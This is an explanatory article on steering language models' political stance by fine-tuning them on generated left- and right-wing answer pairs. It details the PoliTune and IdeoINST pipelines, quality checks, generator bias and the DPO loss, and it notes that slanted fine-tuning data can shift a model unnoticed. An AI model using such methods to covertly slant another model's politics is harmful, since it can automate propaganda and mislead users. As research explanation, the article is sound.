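# Generating ideologically contrasting training data to steer the political stance of language models

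## What does it mean to train a political stance into a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now ask them about politics. Training a political stance into a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, until its answers to political questions consistently lean to one side or an existing lean disappears. Since 2024, several research groups have done this using text from another language model, which they prompted to answer the same question once from the left and once from the right.

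A left-wing answer to the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" might be that it should, because a full-time job ought to cover rent and food, and workers with little bargaining power will not earn that much without a legal minimum. A right-wing answer might be that it should not, because a legal minimum prices the least experienced people out of a first job and hurts small firms most. Two answers that express opposed political positions on the same question are a contrasting pair. The model that writes the answers is the generator model, and the model trained on them is the target model. After training on enough left-wing answers of this kind, the target model will tend to favour a higher minimum wage. It may also shift on issues that the training data did not cover, such as gun control or immigration, and much of the research concerns that possibility.

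### How a model comes to answer questions

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages, books and other text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent voice. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave unfinished sentences to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

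Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to respond to instructions, using example instructions paired with the desired outputs. The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-word prediction on chosen example answers to make similar answers more likely. Preference training comes afterwards and uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

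Current reasoning models go through a further training stage in which a program checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. A program can't check whether a political opinion is correct, so SFT and preference training are the natural methods for changing a stance. Researchers can use a contrasting pair for either method. SFT uses only one side of the pair, while preference training uses both and marks one as preferred.

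Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Left, right and what lies off the line

A model's stance is the political position that its answers express, on one issue or averaged over many. The term implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, prefer "stance" to "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as a fault that needs correcting.

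Most studies place the stance on a single scale from left to right, usually one taken from American party politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores another model's answers) to rate each answer from 0 (strongly conservative) to 100 (strongly progressive). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 US midterm elections, uses a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Other researchers use two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian, as does the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements.

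Much of politics does not fit on a scale. One difficulty is where to put the zero point. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Political Compass has hardly changed since 2001, and that its centre is not guaranteed to match average opinion in any particular country today. Centrism is also hard to place. Ceron and colleagues label both centrist and non-political texts as "neutral", though they acknowledge that centrism is an ideology in its own right.

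Some political dispositions don't fall anywhere on a left–right scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked models to vote on real Swiss referenda. Grok voted No on 94% of them and Mistral on 83%, at similar rates whether Yes was the progressive or the conservative choice. A left–right average would record this aversion to change as moderation. Models with similar scores can also differ in their values. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) rated models on ten traits as well as overall. Claude and one of the Qwen models scored within three points of each other on a 200-point political scale, but differed by more than four points out of twenty on moral certainty.

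### Where models stand before anyone steers them

A language model already has political leanings before it is trained to take a particular stance. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) put 28 contested questions to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, which answered in ordinary prose. A professional debater listed the main arguments on each side, and an LLM judge recorded which of them the answers asserted. The researchers also measured which arguments remained when an answer was limited to 50 words, and how much of the text each argument took up. On all three measures, every model leaned towards libertarian arguments on social questions and left-wing arguments on economic ones. The debater's list contains slightly more arguments on those sides, so even a model that treated all the arguments equally would show a small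 lean.

Khetan and Khetan used role-play instead, with twenty scenarios that pressed the model harder and harder to take a side. Seven of eight models scored roughly 20 to 40 points left of centre on a scale running to 100 in each direction. The exception, Grok, averaged right of centre, but not by a statistically significant amount. These figures overstate the leftward lean, because the same judges scored a deliberately balanced control answer 15.5 points left of centre. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 variations in wording and format. The larger models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. The smallest scored near the centre only because its answers leaned left and right equally often.

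Models lean left less consistently on concrete questions. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and all of them clustered on the centre-left. When eight leading models voted on 48 referenda using the government's summaries, they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and FDP. Questionnaire scores did not predict the direction of the votes.

Tam goes further and suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of tests that force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. When the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 open-ended sentences, it listed considerations on both sides and took neither side. But the eight models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment could also answer without choosing a side, and they still gave more space to one side's arguments. A left-of-centre default on questions of principle looks well established in 2026,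 but its size depends heavily on the test, and it may not appear at all on actual policy decisions.

Much of this lean seems to appear after pretraining. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work, mostly centred on the United States, in which instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. The training data are a likely reason. Ceron and colleagues classified documents from the datasets behind several open models. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.7 and 2.6 in pretraining data, but about 6.3 in the SFT data of one model, OLMo 3, and about 4.5 in its DPO data.

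Reward models can add to the effect. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that the open reward models they tested scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. They then trained their own reward models only on truthfulness datasets, and the same preference appeared in 11 of 12 cases.

A model can already have a political stance before post-training, however. On the eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined, the OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as its tuned successors, but more weakly. The correlation between the stance of the data and the stance of the model rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after SFT. But a correlation does not show whether different data would have produced a different model. Testing that requires changing the data and training again, as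 experiments with contrasting pairs do.

### Prompts, partisan text and contrasting pairs

The easiest way to change a model's stance is to tell it what position to take, which leaves its weights unchanged, but the results are uneven. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) instructed models to advise from a "left" or "right" position, then asked them yes-or-no political questions. Most models, including GPT-4.1, barely shifted, but GPT-5 mini and nano did. Spelling out the desired position on nine topics helped little. Giving four example political questions with answers had more effect, mainly on economic questions and in newer and larger models. Debevc and colleagues produced much larger shifts by giving models a description of a character to play. On an economic axis from −10 to +10, one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model moved from −2.73 to +6.94 as a believer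 in laissez-faire and to −7.42 as a Marxist. However, when assigned a left-wing authoritarian character, most models expressed left-wing economic views without the authoritarianism.

Context can also shift answers when nobody has asked for a slant. In the Algorithms+Elections Project audit, 160 users asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This small shift seemed to be in emphasis, since only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. A prompt's effect lasts only while the prompt is present, whereas training changes how the model answers even when the prompt mentions no politics.

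Before models could generate good enough training data, researchers trained partisan models on text written by partisans. An early project fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 for liberals and another for conservatives. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a single model for both sides. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 4.7 million tweets from each side, using a memory-saving variant of LoRA, to write a tweet from a liberal or conservative perspective when instructed. The model learned each side's emotional and moral tone better than that side's positions on the issues.

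That result is unsurprising given the data. He et al. inferred users' politics from the political accounts they followed, so anything a liberal tweeted counted as a liberal perspective, even a remark about the weather. Only 9.2% of the tweets mentioned a person, place or group that the software could recognise as a subject. No tweet had a counterpart from the other camp on the same point, and the two collections presumably differed in slang, mood and favourite topics as well as in politics.

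Contrasting pairs remove most of these problems. The researcher picks the questions, so the data cover the issues of interest in the proportions the experiment needs. A generator model can write thousands of answers in a day, all in the same register and at about the same length. Each left-wing answer has a right-wing counterpart that differs from it mainly in its politics. This matters most for preference training, which uses the difference between two answers. If the preferred answers were also longer or angrier, the target model would learn length or anger along with the ideology. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), an early example, used left- and right-leaning preference data to move two small models in either direction.

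Unlike tweets written by conservatives, generated right-wing answers are a language model's imitation of what a conservative would say. If the generator itself leans left, these answers may be thinner or cruder than those a committed conservative would give.

### What people want such models for

Much of the research studies the technique to understand a weakness in language models. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own data, and a slant in that data could spread to a model's answers on other topics without anyone noticing. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tests for this by training models on right-wing, left-wing or balanced economic material and then scoring their answers on topics outside economics.

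Political scientists also use partisan models as stand-ins for parties or voters. An ordinary chatbot makes a poor party negotiator because it keeps reverting to neutral description. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a simulation of coalition talks, therefore trains a version of Gemma 3 27B for each party, by SFT and then DPO, until it writes "we will" where it used to write "the party proposes". Other work, such as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), aims to make models less partisan. Contrasting answers can help with this too, if the trainer uses both sides equally or marks a balanced answer as preferred.

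The same method can produce propaganda if different answers are rewarded. Ceron and colleagues warn that control over a model's leaning could help people automate propaganda at scale. Openly partisan chatbots are already on the market. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political. However, a prompt alone can produce such a chatbot, so their existence doesn't prove that anyone has yet sold one trained on contrasting pairs.

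## How are the contrasting answers written?

A pipeline for contrasting pairs has to produce questions on which left and right disagree, and an answer from each side. The two best-documented pipelines date from 2024. *PoliTune* starts with posts that partisans had already published and uses a model to write questions that fit them. IdeoINST, a dataset from the University of Southern California, starts with survey questions and uses a model to write the answers. Later projects have started with other material, such as economic texts or party manifestos.

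### From a social media post to a pair

*PoliTune* took its right-leaning data from Truth Social, a social network with a mostly conservative audience. Its left-leaning data came only from communities with a Democratic outlook in the Reddit Politosphere, a collection of political discussions on Reddit. Because many posts on both sites say little about politics, the researchers used Llama 3 70B to grade every post from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the post had no political content, a 1 meant it had political content from the wrong side, a 2 meant it could serve to express the intended ideology, and a 3 meant it expressed that ideology strongly and explicitly.

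These grades combine ideology and party. For the right-leaning set, the model looked for posts that were "right, republican, and conservative", so it is unclear how it would grade a post by a conservative who dislikes the Republican Party.

Llama 3 70B then wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer. Pairing these instructions with the real posts as replies already gave the researchers a dataset for SFT, with 9,000 samples for the right and 11,000 for the left. But social media posts make poor model answers, because many of them ramble and their style varies from person to person. A small Llama model trained on them wrote in the same way. When the researchers gave it the claim that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, it replied: "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy."

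To get better prose, the team replaced the posts with answers written by Llama 3 70B. For each question, the model wrote the preferred answer in the role of a party supporter, using the post as a starting point. It then wrote an opposed answer as a supporter of the other party, with instructions to stay close to the original in length and in the points argued. Each preference sample consists of the question, the preferred answer and the opposed answer. The right-leaning set had 2,800 samples and the left-leaning set had 2,300.

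The researchers built the left-leaning set separately, using Reddit posts, rather than swapping the labels on the right-leaning pairs. The two sets therefore probably differ in topics and vocabulary as well as in politics. This isn't a problem within a pair, where both answers address the same question, but it matters when comparing the right-trained model with the left-trained one.

The prompts for *PoliTune* appear only in an appendix to the paper's extended version, which seems to contain a copying error. The prompt for the preferred right-leaning answers describes the model as a supporter of the Democratic Party, and the entry for the preferred left-leaning answers is blank. The conference version has no prompt appendix to compare and refers readers to the extended version. The mistake is probably in the appendix and not in the data, because the sample preferred answers in the right-leaning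 set recommend conservative think tanks and attack Joe Biden's record, which a model following the printed prompt would be unlikely to write.

### From a survey question to a pair

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) began building IdeoINST by picking 664 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had asked its survey panel. The questions covered six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science.

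The researchers then used GPT-4 to write more questions. In each round, they drew five at random from the current pool, showed them to GPT-4 as examples and had it write 20 more on the same topic. They wanted varied wording, a mixture of questions and commands, and questions whose answers would reveal a political leaning. They discarded new questions that were too similar to old ones and added the rest to the pool. They repeated this until every topic had at least 1,000 questions, which gave about 6,150 in total.

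The measure of similarity was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. "Should teachers carry guns in class?" and "Should teachers carry guns at school?" have six words each and share four, so they score 8/12, or 0.67. The cut-off was 0.6, so the pool could hold only one of them. But "Is it wise to arm school staff?" shares no words with the first question and would pass. The filter stops near-copies but does little to stop ideas from being repeated in different words. The immigration topic grew from 37 survey questions to 1,042, and many of these presumably overlap in content.

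Chen and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an example about guns. The pool includes a Pew question about whether towns and cities should have the right to pass their own gun laws. GPT-4 uses questions like this one as examples to write new ones, such as whether teachers should have guns in the classroom to protect students. The researchers then send that new question to GPT-4 twice, once for a left-leaning answer and once for a right-leaning one. The left-leaning answer is no, on the grounds that arming teachers is not the solution to school safety and that gun control would do more to keep dangerous weapons out. The right-leaning answer is that teachers who have had training and a psychological evaluation should have the option, which could deter attackers.

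GPT-4 had to write each answer in under 100 words and convey its position through values and arguments, without calling it left-wing or right-wing. This makes the data more useful for an experiment, because a target model cannot fit the data simply by mentioning a party or an ideology. Many questions keep a list of options in the style of the original survey, such as "Yes/No/Unsure/Refused", and the answers often begin by choosing one.

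GPT-4 wrote both IdeoINST answers from the same question, and neither answer depended on the other. In *PoliTune*, the opposed answer responds to the argument in the preferred one, and the question comes from a partisan post. The left-wing answers in the right-leaning set are therefore rebuttals on topics that a conservative chose.

### Why only the position should differ

A target model can pick up length or anger along with the ideology, but only if one side's answers are consistently longer or angrier. If the right-wing answer is twenty words longer in every pair, for example, the model also learns to write longer answers. Random differences are mostly harmless because their effects roughly cancel out, as when the right-wing answer is longer in only half of the pairs. Consistent differences can also mislead researchers who use SFT if they compare a left-trained model with a right-trained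 one and attribute the whole gap to politics.

One sample pair in *PoliTune* comes close to the ideal, because the two answers reach opposite verdicts with nearly the same length, structure and vocabulary. The instruction is to analyse the impact of President Biden's policies on the American economy and society. Both answers open with the same words and say that the analysis "reveals a multitude of" consequences. The preferred answer, which is right-wing, describes these as devastating and says they have harmed millions of Americans, while the opposed answer describes them as positive and says they have improved the lives of millions. "Devastating" is a stronger word than "positive", so the right-wing answer is still slightly more heated.

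Another pair from the same set is much more flawed. The instruction is to explain how you make sure your sources are credible when researching geopolitical history. The preferred, right-leaning answer recommends primary documents and research from think tanks "that share my values", such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, along with Fox News and Breitbart. The opposed answer recommends checking several news outlets against one another and using academic journals and fact-checking sites, and it names the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC.

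These answers differ in politics, since each side trusts different newspapers, but they also differ in method. The right-leaning person looks for sources that agree with them, while the left-leaning person cross-checks. Training a model to prefer the right-leaning answer therefore teaches it poor research habits along with conservatism, and training it to prefer the other answer teaches it good ones. The right-leaning answer is also somewhat of a caricature, because few conservatives would say they judge a source's credibility by whether it shares their values. This is partly because the question doesn't divide left from right, and it probably exists only because a post on Truth Social happened to answer it.

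Length is the easiest of these differences to control, and both pipelines tried to control it. IdeoINST sets a limit of 100 words, and *PoliTune* includes an instruction to match the original's length. Tone is harder to control because strong positions tend to be expressed in strong language. For example, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes twelve political characters for models to play, at levels of intensity from moderate to hardline. The moderate descriptions use hedged language and the hardline ones use absolute language, so a model that plays a hardliner is given both a more extreme position and a more extreme manner. This suits a test of how far a prompt can push a model, but if the same descriptions were used to generate training data, nobody would be able to tell whether the target model had learned an ideology or a tone.

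Differences in the quality of the argument are harder to see, but the pairs that Chen and colleagues print contain several. On whether the law should allow 3D-printed guns, the left-leaning answer supports a ban on the specific grounds that the police cannot trace the weapons, which have no serial numbers, and that buyers can avoid background checks. The right-leaning answer appeals to the Second Amendment, concedes that "responsible regulations" are needed, and offers no practical argument for the guns. A conservative interested in the subject might have pointed out that a ban is almost impossible to enforce against people who print at home.

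The answers also rely on stock phrases. Three right-leaning answers on the economy favour something "that encourages entrepreneurship and job creation". Both printed right-leaning answers on guns contain an almost identical sentence about constitutional rights. Left-leaning answers repeatedly use some form of the word "inclusive". A target model trained on a thousand such answers could learn the phrases more thoroughly than the positions, and an LLM judge might well accept the phrases as evidence of the position.

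Finally, a slanted question can produce two answers that hardly disagree. One of the printed science questions asks for views on climate change scepticism and then asks why such scepticism might be harmful. The right-leaning answer concedes that it could be. Another question asks whether a candidate's stance on racial equality would influence the respondent, and both sides answer "yes" and differ only in their explanations.

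Removing all of these differences would also remove some of the real disagreement, because left and right often disagree about which facts and values are relevant as well as about the conclusion. In the Biden pair, one answer is little more than the other with its adjectives changed. A dataset made entirely of such pairs would isolate the position, but it would contain few of the reasons that real conservatives or progressives give. Researchers have to choose how much of an ideology's usual way of arguing to count as part of the position.

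### Checking the finished answers

The basic check on generated pairs is whether a reader who does not know the intended side can identify it. For IdeoINST, Chen and colleagues asked a volunteer, a US citizen who knew American politics well, to label 180 answers, 30 from each topic, as left, right or neutral. They measured agreement with F1 scores, which for each side combine the share of its answers the volunteer identified with the share of the volunteer's labels for that side that were correct. The scores were 0.91 for the left and 0.92 for the right, where 1 is perfect, and the volunteer judged 24 answers (13%) to be neutral.

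The F1 scores look better than the agreement over all 180 answers, which was only 0.79, so they seem to leave out the neutral answers. At 0.79, the volunteer's labels for about 38 answers did not match the stance GPT-4 was supposed to take. If 24 of those were the neutral answers, the volunteer placed roughly 14 on the opposite side.

The researchers also had GPT-4 label every answer in the dataset without telling it which side the answer was written for. The gap between left and right in these labels was much larger than one would expect from the F1 scores.

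| Topic | Pew questions | Questions in the dataset | Left-leaning answers that GPT-4 labelled left | Right-leaning answers that GPT-4 labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 92 | 1,030 | 98% | 88% |
| Economy and inequality | 94 | 1,011 | almost 100% | 89% |
| Gender and sexuality | 165 | 1,009 | 98% | 43% |
| Immigration | 37 | 1,042 | 99% | 88% |
| Race | 116 | 1,047 | 99% | 53% |
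| Science | 160 | 1,017 | 71% | 35% |

GPT-4 labelled most of the right-leaning answers that failed the test as neutral. These neutral answers made up 64% of all right-leaning answers on science, 49% on gender and 44% on race. GPT-4 also labelled 8% of the right-leaning answers on gender as left-wing, but it did not label any left-leaning answers as right-wing on any topic.

The printed examples suggest a reason. Seven of the thirteen right-leaning answers open with a concession, such as "While I acknowledge that climate change is a reality" or "While the focus on women's rights is commendable", but none of the thirteen left-leaning answers does. The concessions appear in the answers on gender, race, science and universal basic income. The answers on guns and immigration have none, and GPT-4 recognised nearly all of the right-leaning answers on those two topics. The sample is small and hand-picked,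 but it fits the label counts well.

There are two reasons to be cautious about those counts. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and its "neutral" labels matched the volunteer's poorly (F1 score of 0.42). Some answers may also sound neutral because the American right is divided on the subject, as it is on parts of science policy.

Chen and colleagues kept the neutral-sounding answers in the dataset. They argue that a mixture of right-leaning and neutral examples will still move a model to the right. That is reasonable, but the left-leaning and right-leaning training sets differ in how many slanted answers they contain. On gender, almost all the answers in a left-leaning set are recognisably left-wing, while fewer than half of those in the matching right-leaning set are recognisably right-wing. If a model trained on such data moved less far to the right than to the left, that would not show that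 it resists conservative views.

A third dataset has a milder version of the same gap. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* introduces TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements that GPT-3.5 generated fifty pairs at a time, with a topic label for each. The statements stand alone rather than answer a question, and the paper uses them to test reward models, not to train a partisan one. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that was apolitical or on the wrong side. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, then estimated how likely each statement was to be liberal or conservative. Left-leaning statements got an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but right-leaning ones got only 0.65 of being conservative. The difference was smaller with GPT-3.5, which classified 295 of the left-leaning statements and 292 of the right-leaning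 ones correctly in a sample of 300 pairs.

The team found few outright errors among the statements with the lowest scores. More often, the statement took the intended position in the other side's style. One example is the statement that parents should have the freedom to choose early education that fits "their values and preferences". This is the conservative case for school choice in language that a progressive might use. The team report that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two statements alike in style and length, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

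### The generator's own lean

A generator that leans left would be expected to write weaker right-wing answers, and most current models lean left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this lean on subjects that people discuss with chatbots. Its score is the percentage of a model's answers that most judges called liberal minus the percentage that most judges called conservative. Among the alternatives to the original GPT answers, scores ranged from +12.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to +23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The lean also varies by subject. Grok leaned slightly conservative on war and the military, but it was about as liberal as the most liberal models on criminal justice and economic systems.

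A model's political lean in ordinary conversation may not carry over to answers that a researcher asks it to write from one side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared requests for help with writing, requests for information and requests for an opinion. Models took much clearer sides when the user wanted a one-sided text, because they were following an instruction rather than volunteering a view. This helps researchers who generate contrasting pairs. The comparison also suggests that prompts written by a language model draw more hedged answers than prompts built from a fixed template. If so, some of the hedging in IdeoINST may come from its questions, nearly all of which GPT-4 wrote.

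Some evidence suggests that models move further to the right than to the left on request. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models characters to play, added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian", and had them take the Political Compass Test. The right-authoritarian label produced the larger shift in most comparisons. The size of the shift varied greatly by model. Under the right-authoritarian label, Qwen2.5-72B moved more than five points on each axis, while the much smaller Zephyr-7B moved less than two.

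This result can be reconciled with the IdeoINST labels. A model that starts on the left has more room to move right, so a large shift does not mean that it ends up further from the centre. The test also only requires a model to agree or disagree with statements, and strongly agreeing with a conservative statement is much easier than writing eighty words that a conservative would endorse. A generator can therefore readily take the right-wing side but argue it weakly.

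Accuracy may also differ between the sides. In experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots tried to persuade voters to support a candidate, and the researchers checked thousands of the chatbots' factual claims. Most were accurate, but according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, claims supporting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those supporting left-leaning ones, across several countries and models. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model was a particularly bad case.

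These chatbots were campaigning for politicians rather than answering policy questions, so the accuracy gap could be smaller in a dataset like IdeoINST. If the gap does carry over, it is a more serious flaw than a difference in tone. Preference training towards the right would then reward false claims along with conservative ones, while training towards the left would reward accuracy. None of the checks on IdeoINST or TwinViews would have caught this, because they tested which side an answer was on, not whether it was true.

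A generator's political lean can also grow when another model trains on its text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that generated text over-represents the most common views and loses rare ones, so a model trained on it can end up with an exaggerated version of its teacher's social biases. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained each generation of models on text from the one before, and its experiments suggest two tendencies, one towards politically neutral text and one towards left-wing text. The models were very small by current standards, with one to two billion parameters, and were not asked to write from a particular side. Even so, the two tendencies together would produce hedged answers on the right and confident answers on the left in a set of contrasting pairs.

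The label counts above come from GPT-4 in 2024, and a more capable generator would probably write better arguments for both sides. Those arguments could still be unbalanced, so the data need a stricter test than whether a reader can guess the side. Researchers could ask committed conservatives and progressives whether they would give the answers written for their side. They could also have a judge rate both answers in each pair for strength, accuracy and tone, and drop badly matched pairs. Outsiders can run these tests on *PoliTune*, whose data are public, but not on IdeoINST, because Chen and colleagues released only the questions and withheld the answers to prevent misuse.

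## How does training on contrasting pairs change a model?

Training on contrasting pairs changes the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. The changes depend largely on the method's loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. SFT and DPO have different losses, and DPO can make even the preferred answer less likely.

### Supervised fine-tuning on one side

A model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a question x and an answer y consisting of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

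SFT loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(w₁ | x) + log π(w₂ | x, w₁) + …]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the target model gives to y as an answer to x. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce exactly this answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples.

To make a right-leaning model, the trainer uses each right-wing answer as y and leaves out the left-wing answer. Every token counts equally, whether or not it relates to politics, so the model picks up style along with position. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, making one answer more likely makes others less likely, but the loss doesn't determine which. The left-wing answer may even become more likely if it shares a lot of wording with the right-wing one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which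 trains models to write consensus statements, cites this problem as a reason for using DPO, since a model can assign a high probability to both the desired and the undesired text.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO grew out of RLHF, which looks for a model whose answers earn a high score, r(x, y), from the reward model but which stays close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual statement of that goal:

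maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, and the average covers the questions in the data and the answers that π gives to them. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage of training. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

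This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x sum to one. A smaller beta lets the model depart further from the reference model. If one answer earns one point more reward than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

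Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options. It puts the chance that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z(x), but only because both answers respond to the same question. The result is the DPO loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

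DPO loss = −log σ(β × margin)

margin = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Each logarithm in the margin measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The margin is the change for the preferred answer minus the change for the rejected one. The formula no longer contains a reward model, so training requires only the pairs, the model being trained, and a copy of that model from before training.

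Contrasting pairs don't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model, which describes judges who sometimes disagree. When verdicts are mixed, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. But a trainer who wants a right-wing model marks the right-wing answer as preferred every time, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. In practice, the number and size of the training steps limit how far the model shifts as much as beta does.

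### A worked example

Suppose beta is 0.1, as in both *PoliTune* and *Digital Pantheon*, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −38. The preferred answer is then about 55 times less likely. The target model starts as a copy of the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, however unlikely its preferred answer is, because the loss measures only changes from the reference.

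After some training, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 2 to −40, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3 to −41. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 5), or 0.474.

Now suppose training had led to −44 and −45 instead. The preferred answer has fallen by 2 and the rejected answer by 7, so the margin is −2 − (−7), also 5.

| State of the model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss |
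|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | −40 | −41 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both answers fall | −44 | −45 | 5 | 0.474 |

DPO gives the two outcomes the same loss, even though the preferred answer becomes about seven times more likely in the first and seven times less likely in the second. SFT would distinguish them, because its loss on the preferred answer would fall from 42 to 40 in the first and rise to 44 in the second.

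When training lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, that probability moves to texts outside the pair, and the DPO loss has no term for those. They may be other right-wing answers in different words, in which case the model is as fluent as before and its stance has moved as intended, but they may also be evasive answers or garbled text. Even with a log-probability of −40, an exact answer would appear only about four times in a billion billion attempts, so the model's stance depends on how training affects all the other answers it might give. A falling DPO loss is therefore weak evidence about fluency or stance, and researchers have to examine what the model writes.

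DPO reduces the risk of damage by giving less weight to pairs with a large margin. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−β × margin). With β at 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 at a margin of 5 and 0.05 at a margin of about 29. With β at 0.5, it reaches 0.05 at a margin of about 6. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

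The other safeguard is to run SFT before DPO and use the SFT model as the reference. If no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first train one on the preferred answers, so that the reference is closer to the text in the pairs. This matters for contrasting pairs because they are usually written by a model other than the one being trained.

### What the rejected answer adds

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so wording that the two answers share tends to drop out of the margin. In the *PoliTune* pair about President Biden's policies, both answers open with the same 17 words. Raising one answer's probability and lowering the other's have exactly opposite effects on those words, so the effects cancel, and the first words that affect training are the opposing adjectives that follow. SFT on the right-wing answer would also train the model on the shared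 opening. After the answers diverge, shared words cancel only approximately because they follow different text.

When the two answers in a pair are alike except for their political position, more of the training signal comes from that position. For comparison, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style rather than in political position. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each of the models' answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on a topic. On immigration, DPO with UltraFeedback raised the average probability of support by only 0.02.

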